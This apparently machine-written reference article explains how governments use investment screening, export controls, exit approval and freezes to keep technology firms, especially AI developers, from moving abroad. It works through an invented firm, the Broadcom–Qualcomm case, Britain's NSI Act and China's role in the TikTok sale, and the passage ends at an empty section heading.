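# State powers to stop strategic technology firms and their know-how from leaving

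## What leaves when a technology firm leaves

Governments have several legal powers to stop a technology firm, its technology or its key people from going abroad. They can block a foreign purchase, refuse an export licence, withhold consent to a move, freeze property and, in some countries, forbid a named person to travel. They use these powers mainly on firms whose technology they consider important to national security or economic strength. For decades that meant arms, nuclear equipment and semiconductors, and it now also means artificial intelligence (AI). The powers developed separately under different laws, and each applies to something different. Whether a government can keep a firm at home therefore depends on what crosses the border when the firm leaves.

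When a technology firm leaves, six things may leave together or separately: its legal seat, its ownership, its physical assets, its written know-how, its people and its money. A company can re-register abroad and keep every laboratory where it was. A foreign buyer can take it over without relocating anything. Its engineers can resign and start again in another city while the old firm carries on without them.

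### The six parts of a departure

A firm's legal seat is the place under whose law it exists. The seat is an entry in a register and can differ from the place where the firm works. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, filed before selling shares to the public lists Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as the address of its main offices. Moving the seat to another country, which lawyers call redomiciliation, changes the company law that governs the firm but does not move its machines or employees. It also does not always end the old country's claims over the firm. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* reports that Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus after Manus had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

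Ownership means holding a firm's shares, which carry votes and a claim on profits. It can pass to foreigners without anything else moving, and a whole firm can move without changing owners. Votes can also be separated from profits. According to Anthropic's filing, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no share of the profits. A stock-exchange listing can therefore spread a company's shares over many countries without changing who controls it.

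An AI developer's physical assets are mostly compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, found that the United States held about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, with China second at 15%. By Epoch AI's count, five large American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta train leading models of their own, but many developers rent much of their compute. A developer that rents from one of these companies can end the contract when it leaves, but it cannot take the chips.

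The written part of a firm's know-how includes code, designs and laboratory records. In AI it also includes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Written know-how leaves as a copy, so the firm at home may look unchanged. It can also be the most contested part of a sale, as the recommendation algorithm was in the sale of TikTok.

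The rest of a firm's know-how is in people's heads. This tacit knowledge, such as which experiments failed or how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, moves only when people move or teach. Anthropic told investors in a filing that "talent is one of our most important advantages" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). People decide for themselves whether to leave, and most stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 leading researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. But the number of people who leave is a poor measure of how much knowledge goes with them. Two of those ten had founded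 companies, including Yang Zhilin, whose firm Moonshot AI makes the widely used Kimi models.

The last of the six is money, meaning cash, bank accounts, credit and access to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion at the time of its October 2026 filing and its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. A firm cannot move its long-term commitments to suppliers. It can move cash in seconds, but the cash goes through banks, which need the goodwill of the governments that license them.

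*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a shorter list of what a company would have to move to escape the US government's leverage: chips, employees, money and intellectual property. The list rightly omits the legal seat and ownership, because both can change on paper while the government keeps its hold on everything the firm needs to work.

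### The powers and what each one grips

Investment screening allows a government to review foreign purchases of domestic firms or assets, and to block or undo them. Because it applies to changes in ownership, it may not cover a company that moves abroad under its existing owners.

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or technology may leave a country only with a licence. It can apply to a crate of chips or a file sent over the internet. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, US law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The rule exempts citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, according to *Deemed Exports*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

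Exit approval is government consent that a firm needs before it moves its seat, operations or know-how abroad. It is the only one of these powers that targets the move itself, but not every country has it. A freeze forbids anyone to deal in certain property, so the owner still owns it but cannot sell, spend or move it. Some governments can go further and seize the property or put their own manager in charge. An exit ban forbids a named person to leave the country.

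| What may leave | Power with the firmest grip | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Exit approval | Moves from countries that require no approval |
| Ownership | Investment screening | A move with no change of owner |
| Physical assets | Export control; freeze or seizure | Equipment bought or built abroad from the start |
| Written know-how | Export control; exit approval | Published material; copies that nobody notices |
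| People and tacit knowledge | Exit ban; deemed-export rules | Staff already abroad; what people remember |
| Money | Freeze | Funds already held abroad, out of reach of home banks |

State powers are weakest over people. An exit ban keeps a person in the country but cannot make that person work, or work well. Deemed-export rules restrict what a firm may show to some of its staff, but they do not stop an employee from resigning and leaving the country. American law on this point has become narrower. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the definition of releasing technology included using abroad the personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States. The current definition covers inspection by a foreign person and spoken or written exchanges with one. It still applies to an engineer who explains controlled technology to foreign colleagues in another country, but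 it no longer lists the use of remembered knowledge without such an exchange.

### Territory, nationality and inputs

A government also needs a legal connection to the firm before it can use any of these powers. The three main connections are that the firm has something on the state's territory, that the firm or its staff have the state's nationality, and that the firm depends on inputs made with the state's technology. The American export rules use all three, as set out in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (August 2026 version).

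Territory is the simplest connection. The rules cover every item in the United States, including goods only passing through from one foreign country to another. Territory is also the easiest connection to enforce, because officials can go to the building, guard the data centre or stop the shipment. Enforcing the other two depends more on whether the person or company abroad still has something to lose at home.

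A company with its legal seat in Delaware remains American when it opens an office in London, and so does an American engineer who works there. But apart from orders addressed to particular persons, the export rules cover only a fairly narrow set of activities by "US persons" abroad: work related to nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and some support for foreign military intelligence. They do not cover ordinary AI research for a foreign employer.

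The rules reach furthest through inputs. US-origin items remain covered wherever they go, so a chip exported lawfully to one country may need a new licence before it is sent on to another. Foreign products are also covered if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25%, or 10% for a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive items, any amount counts. The rules also cover certain goods with no American parts, if the maker used specified American technology or a plant whose essential equipment derives from it. This matters greatly for AI because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A government that can restrict TSMC's equipment therefore has leverage over TSMC's customers, including those it has never dealt with. The August 2026 text applies similar reasoning to certain model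 weights produced abroad on controlled chips, though the text alone does not show whether officials enforce that provision.

The rules can cover a technology without requiring a licence for it. BIS says a licence is required only where another part of the regulations imposes that requirement, so the government has the option of requiring one but may not have used it. Unclassified technology and software generally fall outside the rules once someone has made them available to the public without restriction, so a company that posts its research openly puts it beyond this form of control for everyone.

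Conversely, under the same rules, unclassified technology can be sent abroad without counting as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, to the required standard, and the sender does not deliberately store it in certain listed countries. Knowingly giving someone the means to decrypt it requires the same authorisation as giving them the technology itself.

### Why AI developers raise the question

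Most strategic industries are hard to move in every respect. The value of a shipyard or a chip plant lies in its heavy equipment, its nearby suppliers and a workforce trained on that equipment. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time, has some assets that can move far faster than others.

Of everything that leaves with a technology firm, an AI model's weights can move the fastest. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Sending it abroad would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or less than half an hour at ten. The file may have taken years of work and a very large computing bill to produce, and once a copy is abroad, no order can reliably bring it back.

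An AI firm's computing capacity is slow to move. Epoch AI estimated that the data-centre power disclosed by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, corresponds to about 1.7 million high-end AI chips. That many chips need buildings, cooling and above all electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a study of where companies can profitably build AI data centres, finds that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives, and that projects can get stuck in queues for permits and grid connections. A developer that wanted to replace its American data centres would have to join those queues.

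Teams also move slowly, though a firm can split them between locations. OpenAI employs around 200 people in London and plans to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States, with an office for 544 due to open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. It is expanding there even though it paused its main British data-centre project in the week before it announced the office, citing regulation and energy costs.

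Stolen or smuggled weights are a real loss to a government. Whoever holds them can run the model, given enough chips, but still lacks most of what is needed to train the next one. Much of the dispute over whether state powers can stop an AI developer from leaving is about how much the chips and staff matter compared with the weights.

### An invented company

A single example makes the powers easier to compare. Northmere is an invented frontier AI developer with its legal seat in the United States. It has 3,000 staff, of whom 750 are foreign nationals and 400 work in London. Three quarters of its compute is in US data centres and the rest is abroad.

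These numbers are within the range of real firms. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *US AI giants are flocking to London* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has taken London offices for 800 people, roughly four times its staff there at the time. The share of foreign nationals is a guess, and possibly a low one for the research teams. Only 31% of the leading AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang describe as working at American institutions in 2019 had earned their first degree in the United States, though many who studied abroad may since have become citizens or permanent residents.

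Nationality matters because a government can use it to restrict some of a firm's employees and not others. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline, as Fortune (2026) reported. A similar order against Northmere could cut off up to 750 of its employees from the models they build, unless the order exempted permanent residents or staff.

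If Northmere's directors wanted to run the company from London, territory would give the US government a hold on the American data centres, the copies of the weights stored there and the bank accounts. Nationality would give it a hold on the company itself, as long as the legal seat stayed in Delaware or another state, and a weaker one on the American staff. Through inputs, it may also reach the chips abroad and the code that the London office received from California. Britain would have its own territorial claim on the 400 people and any equipment in London. BIS states that complying with foreign law does not relieve anyone of American requirements, and that complying with American law does not relieve anyone of foreign ones. The directors could change the legal seat with paperwork, and 400 of the staff are already in London. The difficult part would be moving the other 2,600 people, the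 weights, the money and the three quarters of the compute that is still in the United States.

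## Government review of foreign takeovers

The government could stop a sale of Northmere to a foreign buyer more easily than any other way the firm could leave the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and offices are members, among them Defense, Commerce, State and Justice. CFIUS can attach conditions to a purchase, and the president can forbid it or order the buyer to undo it. Like other investment screening, these powers apply only when a foreign person acquires something.

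### How a CFIUS review works

CFIUS can act only on a "covered transaction". Under rules the US Treasury issued in January 2020, this usually means a deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States is a US business, whoever owns it. Control includes power that the buyer does not intend to use. In one of the Treasury's examples, a foreign company buys half the votes in an American company and promises not to use them for ten years, but CFIUS can still review the deal.

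CFIUS can also review a minority stake in an American business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must give the investor a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information or a role in important decisions. A 4% stake with an observer seat is enough. Critical technologies are mainly items on the government's arms and export-control lists, so an AI developer may count as a critical-technology business once the Commerce Department places export controls on its technology.

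Most filings are voluntary. According to CFIUS's guide, the parties must file only for certain deals involving critical technologies and for deals in which a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in certain US businesses. Many others file because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", after which CFIUS can reopen the deal only in limited circumstances. Not filing is risky because CFIUS can open a review on its own initiative, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

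The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS then investigates for up to 45 more days if it finds a threat that the parties have not resolved, or if a foreign government controls the buyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president has 15 days to announce a decision on any case CFIUS refers. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) says a notice usually takes three and a half to five months, including the time to prepare it.

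Few cases reach the president, and Dechert describes presidential orders to block or unwind a deal as rare. If CFIUS finds a risk that other laws cannot adequately address, it can negotiate or impose conditions, and a member agency then monitors compliance. A buyer cannot avoid review by closing quickly, because the Treasury's definition of a transaction includes completed ones. In 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to divest assets from a purchase it had closed in 2017.

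The changes of 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned which foreign investors should face easier or harder reviews. The White House's investment policy of February 2025 sought to strengthen CFIUS authority over "greenfield" investments, meaning new facilities that foreigners build in the United States, and to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI (White House, 2025). The Treasury announced a fast track for investors from friendly countries, the Known Investor Program, in May 2025. It asked for public comments on the details in February 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Sidley's *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast-Track CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the proposal offers no blanket approval and promises no change to the scope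 or timetable of reviews. Neither initiative would give CFIUS power over an American owner who wants to leave.

### Selling Northmere, moving it, or building abroad

CFIUS's jurisdiction depends on who counts as a foreign person. The term covers foreign nationals, foreign governments, foreign entities and any company that one of these controls. Section 800.220 of the rules, the US Treasury's *Foreign entity* (2020), defines a foreign entity, and its wording had not changed by February 2026. A company organised under foreign law meets the definition if its principal place of business is outside the United States or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges. However, it is not a foreign entity if it can demonstrate that US nationals ultimately own a majority of its equity.

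If a British company under British ownership bought all of Northmere, CFIUS could plainly review the deal. Britain is one of a few favoured states whose investors can qualify for an exemption from the rules on minority stakes, but the exemption does not extend to takeovers. The outcome is less certain if the buyer wants only part of the company. The worked examples in the US Treasury's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, and in the companion list of deals that fall outside the rule, give these results for Northmere:

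| What a foreign buyer acquires | Can CFIUS review it as a takeover? |
|---|---|
| All the shares, with the American directors staying on | Yes |
| The assets of a working US unit, to set up a business abroad | Yes |
| Software with customer lists, branding and domain names | Yes |
| Software alone | No |
| A licence to manufacture with Northmere's technology | No |
| The London office alone | No |

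The result for software alone matters most to an AI developer. The example does not mention model weights, but a sale of weights without staff, customers or brand looks much more like a sale of software than of a business. CFIUS could therefore stop a foreigner from buying Northmere but have no power over a sale of its weights, its most valuable file. However, the Treasury qualifies each "no" with "assuming no other relevant facts", and its rules also cover arrangements designed to evade review, so a buyer that took the weights under one contract and hired the research team under another would risk a review.

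Now suppose nobody buys Northmere. Its directors set up a British parent company, the shareholders exchange their Delaware shares for British ones, and senior management moves to London. The new parent is organised under foreign law, and its principal place of business is abroad, because the rules define that as the place where management directs the company. But if US nationals own 60% of the equity and no foreigner has control, the parent is neither a foreign entity nor a foreign person, so CFIUS has no foreign buyer to review. In an almost identical Treasury example, a company organised and based abroad is not a foreign person when unrelated foreign investors own 45% of it and US nationals own the rest.

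The company has to prove its American ownership, which can be difficult because funds and brokers hold many of a listed company's shares on behalf of others, whom the company may be unable to trace. A US national, for this purpose, is a citizen or someone who owes permanent allegiance to the United States, so a shareholder with only a green card counts as foreign. If one foreign national controls the company, it is a foreign person no matter how many Americans own shares in it. This could matter for AI developers whose founders hold special voting rights.

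If Northmere redomiciled but kept an American subsidiary with staff or data centres, CFIUS could still review a later foreign takeover of the group, because the deal would include a US business. That would change if Northmere moved everything out first. In the Treasury's examples, a foreign company that only exports, licenses technology and gives remote support to American customers, with no staff or assets in the country, is not a US business. A company could therefore move abroad while Americans still owned it and accept a foreign buyer years later, unless CFIUS could show that the sequence was a plan to evade review.

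A new laboratory abroad gives CFIUS even less to review. If Northmere rents a building in London, equips it and hires researchers, no foreign person acquires anything. Putting the laboratory into a British subsidiary makes no difference, since a foreign company that Americans wholly own and control is not a foreign person. But if Northmere contributed an existing US business, including its intellectual property, to a joint venture under foreign control, CFIUS could review the venture even if all its work took place abroad.

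An early version of the 2018 CFIUS reform bill would have let the committee review an American company's transfer of critical technology and related support to a foreign person, even without a takeover. Mondaq's *Revised CFIUS Bill Receives Unanimous Approval in House and Senate Committees* reports that General Electric and IBM were among the opponents because they feared that CFIUS could then block American companies' ventures abroad. The Senate Banking Committee's draft replaced the clause with a new export-control process for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies, according to Covington's *CFIUS Developments Senate Banking Committee Releases Draft Managers Amendment to FIRRMA* (2018). Export-control officials thus remained responsible for controlling technology that leaves without a takeover.

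The US Treasury runs a separate programme for American investment abroad. Its proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would require Americans to report some transactions with foreign persons working on listed technologies, and would forbid others. The programme covers a short list of countries, chiefly China, so a Northmere laboratory in London would ordinarily fall outside it.

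### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

In 2018 CFIUS had to deal with a foreign buyer that was about to become a US company. Broadcom, a chipmaker, had its legal seat in Singapore but most of its staff and facilities in the United States. In November 2017 its chief executive, Hock Tan, announced beside President Trump in the Oval Office that the company would move its seat to the United States. Within days Broadcom made a hostile bid for Qualcomm, an American leader in 5G mobile technology. It revised the bid twice, and its final offer was worth $117 billion.

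*Broadcom's Blocked Acquisition of Qualcomm* (Leiter, Schlager and Vieira, 2018) describes what happened next. Qualcomm resisted, so Broadcom asked Qualcomm's shareholders to elect six Broadcom candidates, enough for a majority of the board. On 29 January 2018, Qualcomm asked CFIUS to review the attempt. On 4 March, two days before the vote, CFIUS ordered the shareholder meeting postponed by 30 days and told Broadcom to give five business days' notice before taking any step to relocate. Four days later, CFIUS found that Broadcom had already broken the notice requirement by taking part in a Singapore court hearing and filing to call a shareholder vote on the relocation. Trump prohibited the takeover on 12 March.

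Goodwin's *President Trump Blocks Broadcom’s Bid to Take Over Qualcomm* (2018) explains that Broadcom would no longer have been a "foreign person" once it had moved its legal domicile. The move was only a couple of weeks away, according to Freshfields' *President Trump Blocks Broadcom Takeover of Qualcomm Despite Re-domiciliation Efforts* (2018). Leiter and colleagues think CFIUS probably believed it had to block the deal then or risk losing all power over it. No president had previously blocked a deal on CFIUS's advice before the companies had signed an agreement.

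The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* barred the takeover, any substantially equivalent one, whether direct or indirect, and any attempt to evade the ban. It named Broadcom's Californian subsidiary as well as the Singapore company. The order did not forbid Broadcom to move to the United States, but moving would not have lifted the ban.

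Under the present definition, Broadcom might have fallen outside CFIUS's jurisdiction even while its seat was in Singapore, if US nationals owned enough of it. The company told Congress that shareholders in the United States owned 90% of it, but such shareholders are not necessarily US nationals, and Broadcom's largest holders were institutions such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which invest other people's money. CFIUS did not explain its legal theory, so the case does not settle how much proof the exception for firms owned by US nationals requires. Northmere's directors would be unwise to rely on that exception merely because most names on their share register were American.

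The five-day notice is the most useful precedent for a government that wants to keep a firm at home. CFIUS used a pending deal to slow a change of legal seat, but it could do so only because there was a foreign bid to review. Leiter and colleagues add that much of the case against Broadcom, such as the fear that it would cut Qualcomm's research spending, would have applied equally to an American buyer, which CFIUS could not have stopped.

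### Britain's power over assets and know-how

Other countries also review takeovers, and China used its review against Meta's purchase of Manus. The British review is unusually broad. The UK Parliament's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021), in the version in force in July 2024, lets the government examine any deal by which a buyer, foreign or British, gains control of a company or a "qualifying asset". Such assets include ideas, information and techniques of economic value, such as trade secrets, source code, algorithms and designs. To link know-how to Britain, the Act requires only that it be used in connection with activities there or with supplying goods or services to people there.

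A buyer gains control of a company when its holding of shares or votes passes 25%, 50% or 75%, or when it becomes able to influence the company's policy materially. It gains control of an asset when it acquires a right that lets it use the asset, or direct its use, more than before. Ministers can call in such a change for review if they reasonably suspect that it has happened or is in preparation, and that it may create a risk to national security. Once a deal is complete, they have six months from the day they learn of it to call it in, and normally no more than five years from completion.

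The University of Warwick's *National security*, written for its researchers, states that companies must notify the government in advance only when someone is acquiring an entity in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Notification is voluntary for a transfer of know-how alone.

The first deal that the government blocked under the Act was a technology licence that involved no sale of shares or of a business. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could then have developed, manufactured and sold products using it. The business secretary stopped the licence on 20 July 2022 on the grounds that the technology had both civilian and military uses and that the Chinese company might have used it to build defence capabilities (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, *Publication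 of notice of final order*, 2022). If an American university had granted the same licence, CFIUS would have had no takeover to review, and any objection would have had to rest on export controls.

The case also shows how much the government relies on parties to report their deals. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) notes that officials learned of the Manchester licence through a voluntary notification. They may never hear of a licence that nobody reports. Employees' know-how caused a further difficulty. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023), the government amended the order in January 2023 to clarify the university's obligations regarding its employees and to let it share the technology in some circumstances with the minister's agreement. The ban on the licence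 remained. The amendment suggests that the university had been unsure what the original order required of its staff.

### If Google moved DeepMind's work to California

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Suppose it now decided to move the laboratory's work to California. The British government could not use the Act to reopen the purchase, because its power over past deals goes back only to 12 November 2020. Google already owns the laboratory, so the move would not take its shareholding past any new threshold.

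Ministers would find it easier to intervene over DeepMind's code and algorithms, which are qualifying assets while the laboratory uses them in Britain. The Act does not exempt transfers to an American parent, so if DeepMind's British company were about to sign its rights over to Google in California, ministers could call in the transfer before it happened. They would still have to show that the transfer would give Google more ability to use or direct those assets than it had before. If contracts within the group already gave Google full rights, ministers would struggle to identify any new control, and copying the files to California would change only where they were stored.

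Ministers would also have to explain why the transfer threatened national security. In the Manchester case they could point to possible military uses by a Chinese company. Google is based in an allied country and has controlled the laboratory for years, so the argument would be harder to make and an order would do much more diplomatic damage.

The Act is even less able to stop staff from leaving. A researcher who transfers to California takes years of experience along, but Google does not acquire a right over an asset just because an employee changes offices. Google could also close the London laboratory without anyone gaining control of anything. Even if ministers could block the transfer of existing code, the researchers could write its successor in California, and the order would then apply to software that was going out of date.

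## China's technology export catalogue and the sale of TikTok

China controls the transfer of know-how directly, whether or not anyone buys a company. Its government publishes a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, and a firm needs a licence to send a restricted technology abroad. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China restricted exports of the kind of software that chooses which videos TikTok shows each user. ByteDance gave up control of the American business in January 2026, but it licensed the recommendation algorithm to the new owners rather than selling it.

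### Three classes and a two-stage licence

The catalogue's legal basis is the State Council's *Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration* (2001), in force since 2002 and revised several times. Under the regulations, a company exports technology when it transfers the technology out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Selling or licensing a patent, passing on a trade secret and providing a technical service all count. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Ministry of Commerce reads this definition as covering every means of transfer. In 2020, Steptoe thought it unclear whether the catalogue also covered disclosure to a foreigner inside China, which American law treats as a deemed export.

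The regulations sort technologies into three classes:

| Class | What the exporter must do | When the contract takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Keep the technology in China | Never |
| Restricted | Obtain a letter of intent, then a licence | On the day officials issue the licence |
| Free | Register the contract | When the parties conclude it |

Officials have three working days to register a contract to export unrestricted technology, and they cannot use registration to delay when the contract takes effect. But the exporter needs the registration certificate to deal with banks, customs, the tax office and the foreign-exchange authorities, so the government learns even about exports it does not restrict.

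The Ministry of Commerce's *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2009) set out two stages for licensing the export of a restricted technology. The company applies to the commerce department of its province, which reviews the application with the provincial science department and has 30 working days to decide. If the departments agree, the company receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. It may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign side or make any binding promise until it has this letter. Once it has a signed contract, it submits a copy with a list of the documents and drawings it will hand over. Officials have 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and to grant or refuse the licence. The two stages can take nine working weeks, not counting the negotiations between them. If the company later wants to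 export something different, it must apply again.

Chinese officials can stop a deal before the parties have properly discussed it, whereas CFIUS usually examines a deal after the parties have agreed its terms. A company that negotiates before applying breaks the Chinese rules, even if officials would have approved the deal.

The grounds for refusal are also wide. Under the 2009 measures, officials ask whether an export would endanger national security, whether it fits China's trade, industrial and science policies, and whether it would help sell Chinese equipment and high-tech products. They could therefore refuse an export on the grounds that it would strengthen a foreign competitor, even if it poses no security risk. A company that exports a restricted technology without a licence risks prosecution for crimes such as smuggling or illegal business operations. In less serious cases, the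 ministry can confiscate the proceeds, impose a fine of one to five times their value and cancel the company's permission to trade abroad. The regulations allow an applicant to challenge a refusal in court.

China regulates military and dual-use technology separately from its technology export catalogue. CISTEC's *Announcement on the Adjustment and Publication of China's Catalogue of Prohibited and Restricted Technology Exports* (2021), a translation with notes by a Japanese export-control body, explains that the catalogue is based on China's foreign trade law and began as part of the country's effort to open up its technology trade when it joined the World Trade Organization. The catalogue's breadth before the 2020 revision is consistent with that origin. It had 150 entries, 33 prohibited and 117 restricted, including, according to Steptoe, techniques for making certain teas and rearing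 pandas.

### The revision of August 2020

President Trump issued two orders against ByteDance before China revised its catalogue. The first, on 6 August 2020, used emergency economic powers to forbid transactions with the company from 20 September. The second, on 14 August, followed the CFIUS review of ByteDance's 2017 purchase of the app Musical.ly and gave the company 90 days to divest the assets that supported TikTok in the United States. Microsoft and Oracle were among the possible buyers.

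China revised the catalogue on 28 August, for the first time since 2008. Pillsbury, a law firm, counts 53 changes: 23 new restricted entries, 21 amended entries and nine deletions. The new entries included cashmere goat breeding, drones, lasers and encryption. Pillsbury lists recommendation technology among the new entries, but Baker McKenzie, another law firm, explains that the ministries added it by widening an existing entry for information processing.

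The ministries added five items to the entry, according to *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Item 21 reads "Personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", with no threshold for performance or number of users. Item 18 covers artificial intelligence interactive interfaces, such as speech recognition, microphone arrays and the software that wakes a device when someone speaks to it. The other three items cover speech synthesis, the evaluation of spoken language and the automatic marking of written work.

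The text did not name TikTok or ByteDance. The next day, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who said that items 18 and 21 might apply to ByteDance's technology. Cui advised the company to consider whether it needed to suspend substantive negotiations. CSET's translator took the article as a sign that the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale, but thought that quoting an academic instead of an official left Beijing the option of allowing it. ByteDance promised on 30 August to comply with the revised catalogue.

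The Ministry of Commerce denied any connection to the TikTok sale, saying the revision was routine and not aimed at any specific company (Zhong, 2020, *'No bias in tech export curbs'*). There was some support for this. By its own account, the ministry had been working on the revision since 2018, and most of the changes had nothing to do with apps. But the long preparation does not explain why the ministries published the revision during the sale talks.

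After the revision, the rule against negotiating without a letter of intent applied to ByteDance, which was already negotiating. The first American deadline, 20 September, was 23 days away. If ByteDance had applied on the first working day after the revision, the 30 working days allowed for the letter of intent would have run well into October. Beijing could therefore have prevented a lawful sale of the algorithm before the deadline just by taking the full time allowed.

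### From a proposed sale to a licence

ByteDance rejected Microsoft's offer in mid-September 2020. China Briefing's *Why is China Introducing New Export Controls?* (2020) cites a Washington Post report that ByteDance had told Microsoft its algorithm was not for sale. Trump then gave preliminary approval to a plan under which Oracle and the retailer Walmart would together take up to 20% of a new company, TikTok Global. Oracle would host the American data and could inspect the source code, but ByteDance would keep the algorithm. Also in September, ByteDance applied to Beijing's commerce bureau for an export licence.

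The plan stalled in the United States before China announced any decision on the licence. Federal judges blocked the restrictions on TikTok in the autumn, and the government did not enforce the divestment deadline when it passed in December. President Biden revoked the 6 August order in June 2021.

China stated its position more openly in March 2023, when the Ministry of Commerce said it would firmly oppose a forced sale and that any sale would involve a technology export needing its approval. In April 2024 the US Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". The divestiture qualified only if the president found that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app. Under the act, a stake of 20% or more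 held by Chinese persons counted as control. The act also ruled out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm.

American law now required TikTok to separate from ByteDance, including over the technology that China would not release without a licence. In their court challenge, TikTok and ByteDance argued that divestment was impossible, partly because the Chinese government had made clear that it would not permit a sale of the recommendation engine. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act on 17 January 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, relying on the government's interest in keeping the data of about 170 million American users from China. The Court noted that ByteDance owned the algorithm and developed and maintained it in China, but the Chinese restriction did not excuse the company from the act.

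TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. Trump returned to office on 20 January, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the act, and renewed the order several times that year. An agreement was close in early April 2025 when he announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods. ByteDance then said important matters remained unresolved and that any agreement needed approval under Chinese law. Trump told reporters that China had changed its position because of the tariffs and would have approved the deal in 15 minutes if he had reduced them.

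The two governments agreed on a framework during trade talks in Madrid in September 2025. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said that it included licensing the right to use the algorithm and other intellectual property, and entrusting a partner with American user data and content security. On 25 September Trump declared that the planned joint venture would be a qualified divestiture. The deal closed on 22 January 2026 and divided TikTok as follows:

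| Part of TikTok | Arrangement after January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the algorithm | Stays with ByteDance |
| Use of the algorithm in the United States | Licensed to the joint venture |
| Training of the American version | The joint venture retrains it on American users' data |
| American user data and content moderation | The joint venture is responsible; Oracle's US cloud holds the data and the algorithm |
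| Advertising, online shopping and links with TikTok elsewhere | Stay with TikTok companies under ByteDance |
| Shares in the joint venture | ByteDance 19.9%; Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX 15% each; other investors the rest |

Retraining on American data changes what the system has learned about its users but does not require a new design, so the American version can still rely on ByteDance's code and methods. When the deal closed, the companies did not publish the licence or say whether the joint venture would receive ByteDance's later improvements. Regular updates would keep the American version competitive but would also look like the cooperation that the act forbids.

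Beijing's approval is less clear than the deal the companies announced. In September 2025 Chinese officials promised to examine the technology export and intellectual property licensing according to law. A White House official said in January 2026 that both governments had approved the deal. Beijing did not publish an export licence or its terms when the deal closed, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had cleared the source code, a trained copy of the system or a narrower right of use. Any of these could count as an export under the 2001 regulations, because licensing technology for use abroad is a transfer even if the owner keeps ownership.

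### Later revisions and the 2026 draft on AI

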